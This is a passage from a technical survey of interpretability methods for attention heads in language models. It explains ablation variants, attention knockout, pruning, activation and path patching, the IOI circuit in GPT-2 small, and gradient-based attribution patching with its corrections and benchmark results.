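| Mean | the average of a(x′) over the reference set | the effect of losing whatever varies between prompts |
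| Resample | a(x′) for one x′ drawn at random | the effect of receiving another prompt's information |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace a head's output a(x) with a value that carries no information about the current prompt x. Adding random noise to a(x) is a weaker intervention because part of the original signal remains.

Suppose a head writes 3 plus or minus 1 in some direction of the residual stream. It writes 4 when the right answer is "yes" and 2 when it is "no", and both are equally common. The 3 is the same on every prompt, so only the plus or minus 1 carries the task. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation writes 3 every time, which removes only the part that carries the task. Now compare this head with another that writes plus or minus 2 and has no constant part. The average size of the change in each head's output is:

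| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ± 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 ± 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If larger changes do more damage, zero ablation ranks the first head higher and mean ablation ranks the second higher. The mean ranking is the better guide to which head carries more of the task. The zero result is still informative, because later layers may depend on the constant 3. If they do, the model needs the first head on every prompt, whether or not the prompt involves the task.

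Mean and resample ablation have the same averages in this table, but their effects on individual prompts differ. For the first head, mean ablation shifts the output by 1 on every prompt. Resampling leaves the output unchanged on half the prompts and shifts it by 2 on the other half, to the value for the opposite answer. Resampling also uses only outputs that the head really produces. This head never writes 0 or 3, the values that zero and mean ablation substitute, and later layers may react oddly to values that did not occur in training.

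Heads with a large constant part occur in trained models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ablated the heads of Pythia models one at a time and ranked them by the change in the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads were attention sinks, in which every position attends to the first token. A head that attends only to the first token writes the same vector at every position. The study therefore filtered these heads out before looking for ones with interpretable behaviour. It dropped any head whose attention to the first token rose for every query between a checkpoint before the capability emerged and one after. Dropping the heads that attend most to the first token would not have been enough, because some heads were still turning into sinks.

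### Which prompts the average comes from

Two papers that report mean ablation may have removed different things. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) averages each head's activations over all token positions in 96 IOI prompts. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* averages them over 500 samples of general English, each 3,000 tokens long, and cuts the averages to the length of the current prompt, which implies a separate average for each position.

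Suppose a head signals on every IOI prompt that a name should come next. Replacing its output with an average over IOI prompts keeps that signal, so this average is suited to finding the heads that choose between "Mary" and "John". An average over general text mostly removes the signal, so it also finds heads that help the model recognise what kind of word belongs there. Wang and colleagues wanted to isolate the choice of name, so they averaged over versions of the sentences with random names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about who was who.

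### When zero and mean ablation disagree

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads it identified as most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. The two methods caused similar total damage for this set of heads, but they could still rank the individual heads differently.

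*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on individual units, not heads. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The average activations in these models are almost zero, so both methods insert nearly the same value. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. If heads behave like these units, the choice of method matters more in GPT-2, the model used in much of the IOI research, than in the newer models.

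For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone and checked how well the ranking picked out backup heads, which take over when others fail. The probability that a backup head ranked above another head was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance.

In a 2026 experiment on induction, the two methods gave contradictory results. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find its source, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and measured the change in the feature:

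| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation points to head 3 as the source of the feature. Mean ablation does not support this. Under mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, and removing it strengthens the feature. Neither method points to head 6, which had the largest effect on the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences. Head 6 did drive another feature, related to parallel phrasing, which fell by about 30% when the head was removed by either method.

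The researcher concluded that the link between head 3 and the feature came from setting the head's output to an unnatural zero. That may be right, but the researcher computed the mean over the same induction prompts, which all contain a repetition. If head 3 signals "this token has occurred before" on every prompt, the signal is part of the mean, and mean ablation preserves it. Averaging over prompts without repetition would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and the researcher did not try resample ablation.

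### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson give a general explanation of why these methods disagree. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. One is deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, which is what an ablation should measure. The other is spoofing, where the replacement inserts misleading information. Later layers may then treat the prompt as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

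To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss over the task's prompts when a replaces a(x)

The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. There is no formula for a*, so gradient descent starts from the mean and adjusts it to reduce the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed.

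No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. Resampling uses a random mixture of values, and the average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss of the best single value. The best constant carries no information about the prompt either, so any extra damage from the older methods must come from spoofing.

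Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They also compared each method's ranking of these components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier way to isolate deletion.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
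|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant replacement, so roughly eight ninths of the effect measured with zero ablation came from the choice of replacement rather than from lost information. With mean ablation, the share was still two thirds.

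Spoofing also affects judgements about whole circuits, which researchers test by ablating everything outside them. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, a search algorithm found IOI circuits that were smaller than the one researchers built by hand and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. The hand-built circuit was much closer to the best available than it appeared under the older methods.

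Optimal ablation still leaves in any part of a head's output that is constant across the task. In the example above, a* could well be close to 3, and a head that supplied only a necessary constant would score zero. The method therefore measures how much the model depends on a head for information about the prompt, not whether the model could run without that head. It also can't fully remove spoofing, since every possible constant may convey some information to later layers. It requires an optimisation for each head instead of one extra run, and the best constants change when other components are ablated too.

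### Attention knockout

A head may attend to several positions for different reasons, and removing the head removes all of these links at once. Attention knockout blocks only chosen links, such as those from the last token to the subject of the sentence. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which named the method, stops position r from attending to position c by setting r's attention score for c to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero.

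Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words, in all heads of nine neighbouring layers at a time in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. Removing whole heads could not show this, because that doesn't separate the effects of attending to different words.

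Knockout can also test whether a head matters because of the attention pattern it is thought to have. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and either replaced their outputs with averages or blocked only the attention links typical of induction. In one task, the model was given ten labelled examples and had to classify whether a four-letter sequence repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", where guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

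| Condition | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| 1% of heads removed, highest-scoring | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Induction links blocked in the same heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| 1% of heads removed, chosen at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 3% of heads removed, highest-scoring | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction links blocked in the same heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the links in 1% of the heads lowered performance by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for removing the heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter for the task largely because of those links. In InternLM2-20B, however, blocking the links lowered performance more than removing the heads did, especially at 3% of heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* takes this as a sign that the heads depend on their usual pattern.

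The softmax is another possible explanation. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking a link redistributes its attention to the remaining ones. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the right token and 0.15 and 0.05 to two others. Blocking the first link raises the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head now writes at full strength from tokens that had received little attention. Mean ablation would have given a neutral output. Knockout can therefore cause spoofing too, and the difference between the two results doesn't measure exactly how much of a head's work passes through a given link.

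For this reason, a knockout needs a comparison in which the researcher blocks other links. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* looks for heads that connect an item with a cultural identity, and as a control it blocks the link to an identity that doesn't belong to the item. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks links of other kinds in the same layers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* blocks the same links in random sets of heads. It selects its main heads by their attention alone, so the outcome of the knockout can't influence the selection.

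### What the pruning studies found

The idea that models can work without most of their heads goes back to two papers from 2019, both mainly about machine translation. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Translation models at the time had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set heads to zero one at a time in an English–French translation model with a BLEU score of 36.05. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and four of those eight removals improved the translations. They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with the least important according to a gradient-based estimate. They could remove about 20%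 of the heads without noticeable harm, and about 40% in a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

The effect of removing several heads together can't be found by adding up their individual effects. In the encoder, 88 of the 96 heads could be removed individually without a significant difference, but removing 80% of the heads together brought BLEU down to around 30. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both eliminates the function. Michel and colleagues therefore call a head with no individual effect redundant "given the rest of the model".

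Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates. In an English–Russian model, they closed 38 of 48 encoder gates and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, a model with four encoder heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

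But the encoder's weights could change during this process. As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to the remaining heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment shows that ten heads can be enough after further training, but it doesn't show that the other 38 did nothing in the original model.

The extra heads may also help the model learn. Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with as few heads as the pruned models had, and these translated worse. A pruned model with 26 of its 144 heads remaining across the encoder and decoder scored 28.90, while a model trained from scratch with 26 heads scored 28.41.

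Most of the heads that survived longest had a clear role, such as attending to an adjacent word or following a grammatical relation. Voita and colleagues found positional heads to be among the most important, although Kadem and Zheng report in their review that the paper found the opposite.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which some heads are surplus. If the data contain F hidden features and the model has H heads, removing about H − F heads does little harm to performance and leaves roughly one head per feature. The surplus heads still add noise to the output, because under an ordinary softmax a head that doesn't attend to the relevant token has to attend to something else.

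The number of heads that can be removed also depends on the test. Michel and colleagues could prune about 40% of BERT's heads when it judged pairs of sentences, but up to 60% when it classified the sentiment of film reviews. A head that makes no difference to classifying film reviews may still matter for other text.

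## Swapping a head's output between two prompts, and estimating the swap with gradients

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but not what information the head supplies. To narrow that down, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a head's output from one run into the other, and check whether the answer shifts toward the one for the prompt the output came from.

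### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store every head's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its stored value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

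If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the head's output was enough to carry the difference between the two buildings. The usual score divides the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

patching score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so patching this head closed half of the gap between the two prompts. A head gets a negative score if patching it lowers LD, which favors the wrong answer.

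A head can get a positive score without supplying the right answer. If a patch only removed the model's preference between the two cities, the logit difference would be 0 and the score 0.25. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the same effect scores 0.5 on IOI prompts that mirror each other, because the logit difference there runs from −x to x. He suggests comparing "Paris" with a third city, such as "Berlin". A patch that only suppresses "Rome" doesn't change that difference.

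Anything the two prompts have in common cancels out, as it does when mean ablation uses an average over IOI prompts. Patching between two IOI sentences therefore does not identify the heads that detect that a name is needed. Some biases do not cancel this way. For example, GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", about a third of the logit difference Nanda was studying. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged removes this bias.

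Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This is the counterfactual ablation that Li and Janson used as a yardstick. The two directions can give opposite results when two heads work together:

| How the two heads combine | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | the answer recovers | nothing changes |
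| The model needs both | nothing changes | the answer is lost |

Copying a head's output from the clean prompt to the corrupted one tests whether the head is sufficient, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. A null result in one direction therefore doesn't justify dropping the head.

### Path patching

Like ablation, activation patching measures a head's total effect. To find out which head feeds which, Wang and colleagues developed path patching for their study of the IOI task. It tests the connection between a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which can be the logits or the queries, keys or values of a later head:

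1. Run the original prompt and an altered prompt, and store all the head outputs from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

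Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Each test takes four forward passes, but the two from step 1 are stored and can be reused for every sender. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### The IOI circuit, traced backwards from the logits

The original prompts were IOI sentences ("When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"), with the two names in either order. Wang and colleagues drew the names from a list of 100 and the places and objects from a list of 20. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The altered prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Peter gave a drink to", so nothing singled out one name as the answer.

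To solve the task, a model can find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The search worked backward from the logits, at each stage identifying the earlier heads that fed the ones already found.

| Class, in order of discovery | Heads | What they do | Where the search found their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it | on the logits |
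| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and lower their logits | on the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from it | in the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, and less clearly 0.10 | at the second "John", attend to the first | in the S-inhibition heads' values (0.10: keys) |
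| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, and less clearly 5.8, 5.9 | at the second "John", attend to the word after the first | in the S-inhibition heads' values (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | at the word after the first "John", attend to "John" | in the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | eight heads | copy the name when the name movers are missing | on the logits, after removing the name movers |

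The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four of these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

To learn what the S-inhibition heads write, they used ordinary activation patching. They copied the four heads' outputs from sentences in which the position of the first "John", the identity of the repeated name, or both had changed. The logit difference came out as follows:

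| Repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fits these six values fairly well. Each variable is 1 for the original and −1 for the reverse, and name is 0 for an unrelated name. So the heads' output gives the name movers information about both which name to avoid and where it is, and the position has more than twice the effect. Adding text before the source sentences left the logit difference at 3.57, so the position signal seems to record the distance between the two occurrences of "John", not their place in the text.

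Unexpectedly, the induction heads supply information about a name's position here. They attend to "went" or "and", and copying that word would not give the answer. When Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with the names' positions changed, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as it had for the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

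Wang and colleagues did not check in the weights how the duplicate-token heads recognise a match, and they did not study the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

They then tested the 26 heads together. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's. They measured F(C) by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average on the three-name sentences. The circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

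Faithfulness measures whether the circuit performs as well as the model. The gap between F(M) and F(C) was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56. This test can't detect missing parts when the model has spares. If a model contained two parallel circuits and either was enough for the task, a description of just one would be perfectly faithful but omit half the mechanism.

Completeness deals with that case. For any set K of heads in the circuit, remove K from both the circuit and the full model and compare the results:

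incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything that matters, both should get worse by the same amount. The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. The differences were small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation.

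Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. A backup head does nothing until the name movers are removed, so the test first removes some other heads and then measures what difference the head makes. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04. This is a low threshold, which implies that some of the 26 heads contribute very little.

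A smaller circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the less clear cases has 13 heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit. But removing whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because the full model kept working much better than it did. The targeted search gave similarly bad scores for both circuits.

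If GPT-2 small relies on finding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating the right answer should cause errors. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With "John" in the inserted sentence instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, but the result supports the main route through the heads and doesn't depend on any choice of ablation. The claim that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism has much weaker support, given the score of 3.09.

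### How the corrupted prompt and the metric change the list

Zhang and Nanda tested how many of these heads activation patching finds by itself. They corrupted the second "John" either by changing it to "Mary", which gives another valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer, or by adding strong random noise to its embedding. They patched each head at all positions, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as found if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean.

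| Corruption and metric | Name movers | Negative name movers | S-inhibition | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Other name, probability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

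Every head on these lists belongs to the IOI circuit, but each list is far from complete and leaves out at least two of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the circuit required both path patching and manual inspection.

Adding noise to the name's embedding and measuring the logit difference found the most heads, but "Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends replacing the name instead. Noise gives the model an input unlike anything it has seen, which can break the mechanism under study. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the right answer, although the original study's evidence was that it helps. This head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, and that pattern largely disappeared when the embedding was noisy. The choice also affected results outside the IOI task. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the MLPs around layer 16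 look central to recalling facts, with a peak effect two to five times as high as when the subject of the sentence was replaced.

They prefer the logit difference as a metric because probability can hide components that hurt the answer. If the right answer's probability is already near zero on the corrupted prompt, a harmful head can hardly lower it further, but the logit difference can still fall.

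The corrupted prompt also limits which heads patching can find. Changing only the second "John" leaves everything before it identical in both runs. The previous-token heads act at the word after the first "John", so copying their output there changes nothing, however important they are. Finding them requires a corrupted prompt that changes an earlier word.

### Attribution patching

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda developed attribution patching, which estimates all of these results at once.

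Write M(a) for the logit difference in the corrupted run as a function of one head's output a. Activation patching measures M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted). If the patch is a small change, the slope of M at the starting point predicts the result:

M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M(a_corrupted)

The gradient ∇M gives how fast the logit difference changes with each number in the head's output. Suppose the output has two numbers and goes from (0, 1) in the corrupted run to (2, 0) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The first number rises by 2 and the second falls by 1, so the estimated change in the logit difference is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

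One backward pass gives the gradient for every head at every position. The estimate therefore takes two forward passes, to get the clean and corrupted outputs, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. In the GPT-2 XL example, patching takes 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda admits that the advantage is smaller in practice, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads. In GPT-2 small, the first step takes just 144 patches per prompt, so there is little reason to estimate.

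For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimate good for head outputs and for queries, keys and values, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. The method assumes a small change, and a single head usually adds little compared with the rest of the stream. He recommends using the estimate to generate hypotheses, then testing the top candidates with real patching. For that purpose, missing an important head is worse than including an unimportant one, because the later patching can rule out heads on the list but won't test those left off it.

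Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) measured how good such a shortlist is in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. Their intervention forces a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. They used gradients to rank combinations of a head and a type of link between words, then tested only the top ones, which saved more than 96% of the computation. They scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the combinations that actually improve the translation come first. When the gradient was taken of a metric comparing the right word with wrong alternatives, average precision was between 0.45 and 0.68 across seven set-ups. When it was taken of the right word's log-probability alone, average precision was below 0.04 in six of the seven.

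### Where a gradient goes wrong

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the corrupted value and the clean one. It can be far off for a function like the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Moving x from −6 to 6 raises σ from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of 0.995. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, about a thirtieth of the true change. The estimate is equally poor when starting from 6, because the slope there is the same.

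Attention heads contain this function, because a softmax over two positions is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one name on the corrupted prompt and to the other on the clean prompt. An earlier head that causes this switch through the queries may look unimportant, since a tiny change in the queries has almost no effect on either prompt.

Integrated gradients can correct the estimate by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values. With enough points this gives the true patching effect, but each head needs its own series of backward passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Moving all the components from corrupted to clean together takes only ten, but the scores then include interactions between components, so they no longer estimate the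 effect of changing a single head. AtP*, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs about as much computation as the plain estimate. It changes how the gradient passes back through the attention softmax, and it drops some gradient contributions because positive and negative ones can cancel out.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. With δ for the change in the head's output,

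true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Writing out this matrix would be far too expensive, but the correction only needs its product with δ. A second backward pass provides that, and the whole calculation takes about three times as long as one backward pass. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct the estimate at each one. Applied to the sigmoid, the methods give:

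| Method | Estimated change from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|
| True change | 0.995 |
| Gradient at the start | 0.030 |
| Gradient plus one second-order correction | 0.206 |
| Five steps, each with a second-order correction | 0.991 |
| Integrated gradients with ten points | 0.994 |

A single correction is still far off, since the curve's bend at −6 gives little warning of the steep part ahead.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the patched component. Their evidence comes mainly from MLP neurons, which have a curved activation function. The error depends on the curvature from the neuron to the final metric, which was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimate gave errors above 750%. A head's output has no activation function and adds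 directly to the residual stream, so for heads the curvature can only come from later layers.

For attention heads, they measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
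| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

The correction works well in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one correction doubles the error because the change is too large for a single step, and even five steps help only modestly. On the factual task, multi-step correction and integrated gradients both level off near 40%, although in theory both approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Since the two methods agree so closely, the cause is probably not too few steps. The methods may be estimating a different quantity from the one the patching measured.

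Zhang and Wang also compared the correction with their own implementation of AtP*, which has no official code. On the heads of Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4% for the plain estimate, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for one second-order correction. These errors are lower than those in the table because they aren't measured mainly on the most important heads.

#### Head 4.11

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is the clearest case of a head misranked by the gradient estimate. Over 50 IOI prompts, activation patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of the 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so someone who patched only the top 20 heads by gradient estimate would have missed it. A second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

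Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head and explain the error by the way it detects repeated names, but Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head in the original study. The label doesn't affect the rankings, but Zhang and Wang's explanation depends on it. The error may instead come from the head's place in the circuit. Its output affects the answer through the induction heads' keys, then the S-inhibition heads, then the name movers' queries, and each stage adds curvature.

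Such misrankings affect which heads are included in a circuit more than they affect the overall order. On the same prompts, the plain estimate found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the corrected one found all 20. Over all 144 heads, the rank correlation with activation patching was 0.568 for the plain estimate and 0.567 for the corrected one.

#### Checking only some of the heads

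A large correction relative to the estimate, measured by |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|), can be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. This ratio was 1.32 for head 4.11, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of those flagged were that far off, so the ratio is a reasonable way to decide what to patch next but a poor basis for rejecting a result.

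Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use real patches to find where the estimate is wrong. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and the estimate for a given component tended to err in the same direction across prompts. For the heads of two Qwen models, they patched some heads on a set of calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its estimates on new prompts. On a factual task, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the calibration patches directly as the answer was 6 to 15 times worse. They project that the method saves more computation than calibration requires within a few thousand prompts, so it suits large surveys better than the study of a single circuit.

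### Results on a shared benchmark

Accurate scores for single heads don't guarantee a good circuit, because heads interact. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on fixed models, tasks and pairs of prompts. In its circuit track, each method ranks the parts of a model. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking and measures how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The best results came from attribution methods and from methods that learn by optimisation which parts to switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

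Zhang and Wang tested their correction with the benchmark's official evaluation. They scored edges, which are the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. In each cell below, the first number measures how much of the model's performance the circuits recover (higher is better), and the second measures how far their performance departs from the model's, above or below (lower is better).

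| IOI task in | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients, all components together | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |

A recovery score above 1 means that the circuits outperform the whole model on average. This can happen because the ranking adds helpful edges first and leaves out those that work against the answer, such as the ones from negative name movers. A very high score therefore suggests that the circuit is selective, and the second number better shows whether it behaves like the model. The five-step correction beat both other methods on both numbers in five of the six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang completed. The exception was the IOI task in Gemma-2-2B, where the plain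 gradient estimate produced the circuits that stayed closest to the model.

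## Finding groups of heads that depend on or replace one another

Adding up the scores of single heads gives the wrong total when heads can do each other's work or when one needs another. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 4 logits. In one case, either head A or head B can supply all 4, and in the other, the model needs both heads to produce them. The table gives the logits that the model loses when an experimenter removes heads, and the logits it regains when the experimenter restores one head in a corrupted run:

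| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A alone | Restore B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The model needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pair is worth 4 logits in both rows. But when either head is enough, the removal scores add up to 0 and the restoration scores to 8, and when the model needs both, they add up to 8 and 0. The size of the discrepancy is called the interaction:

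interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

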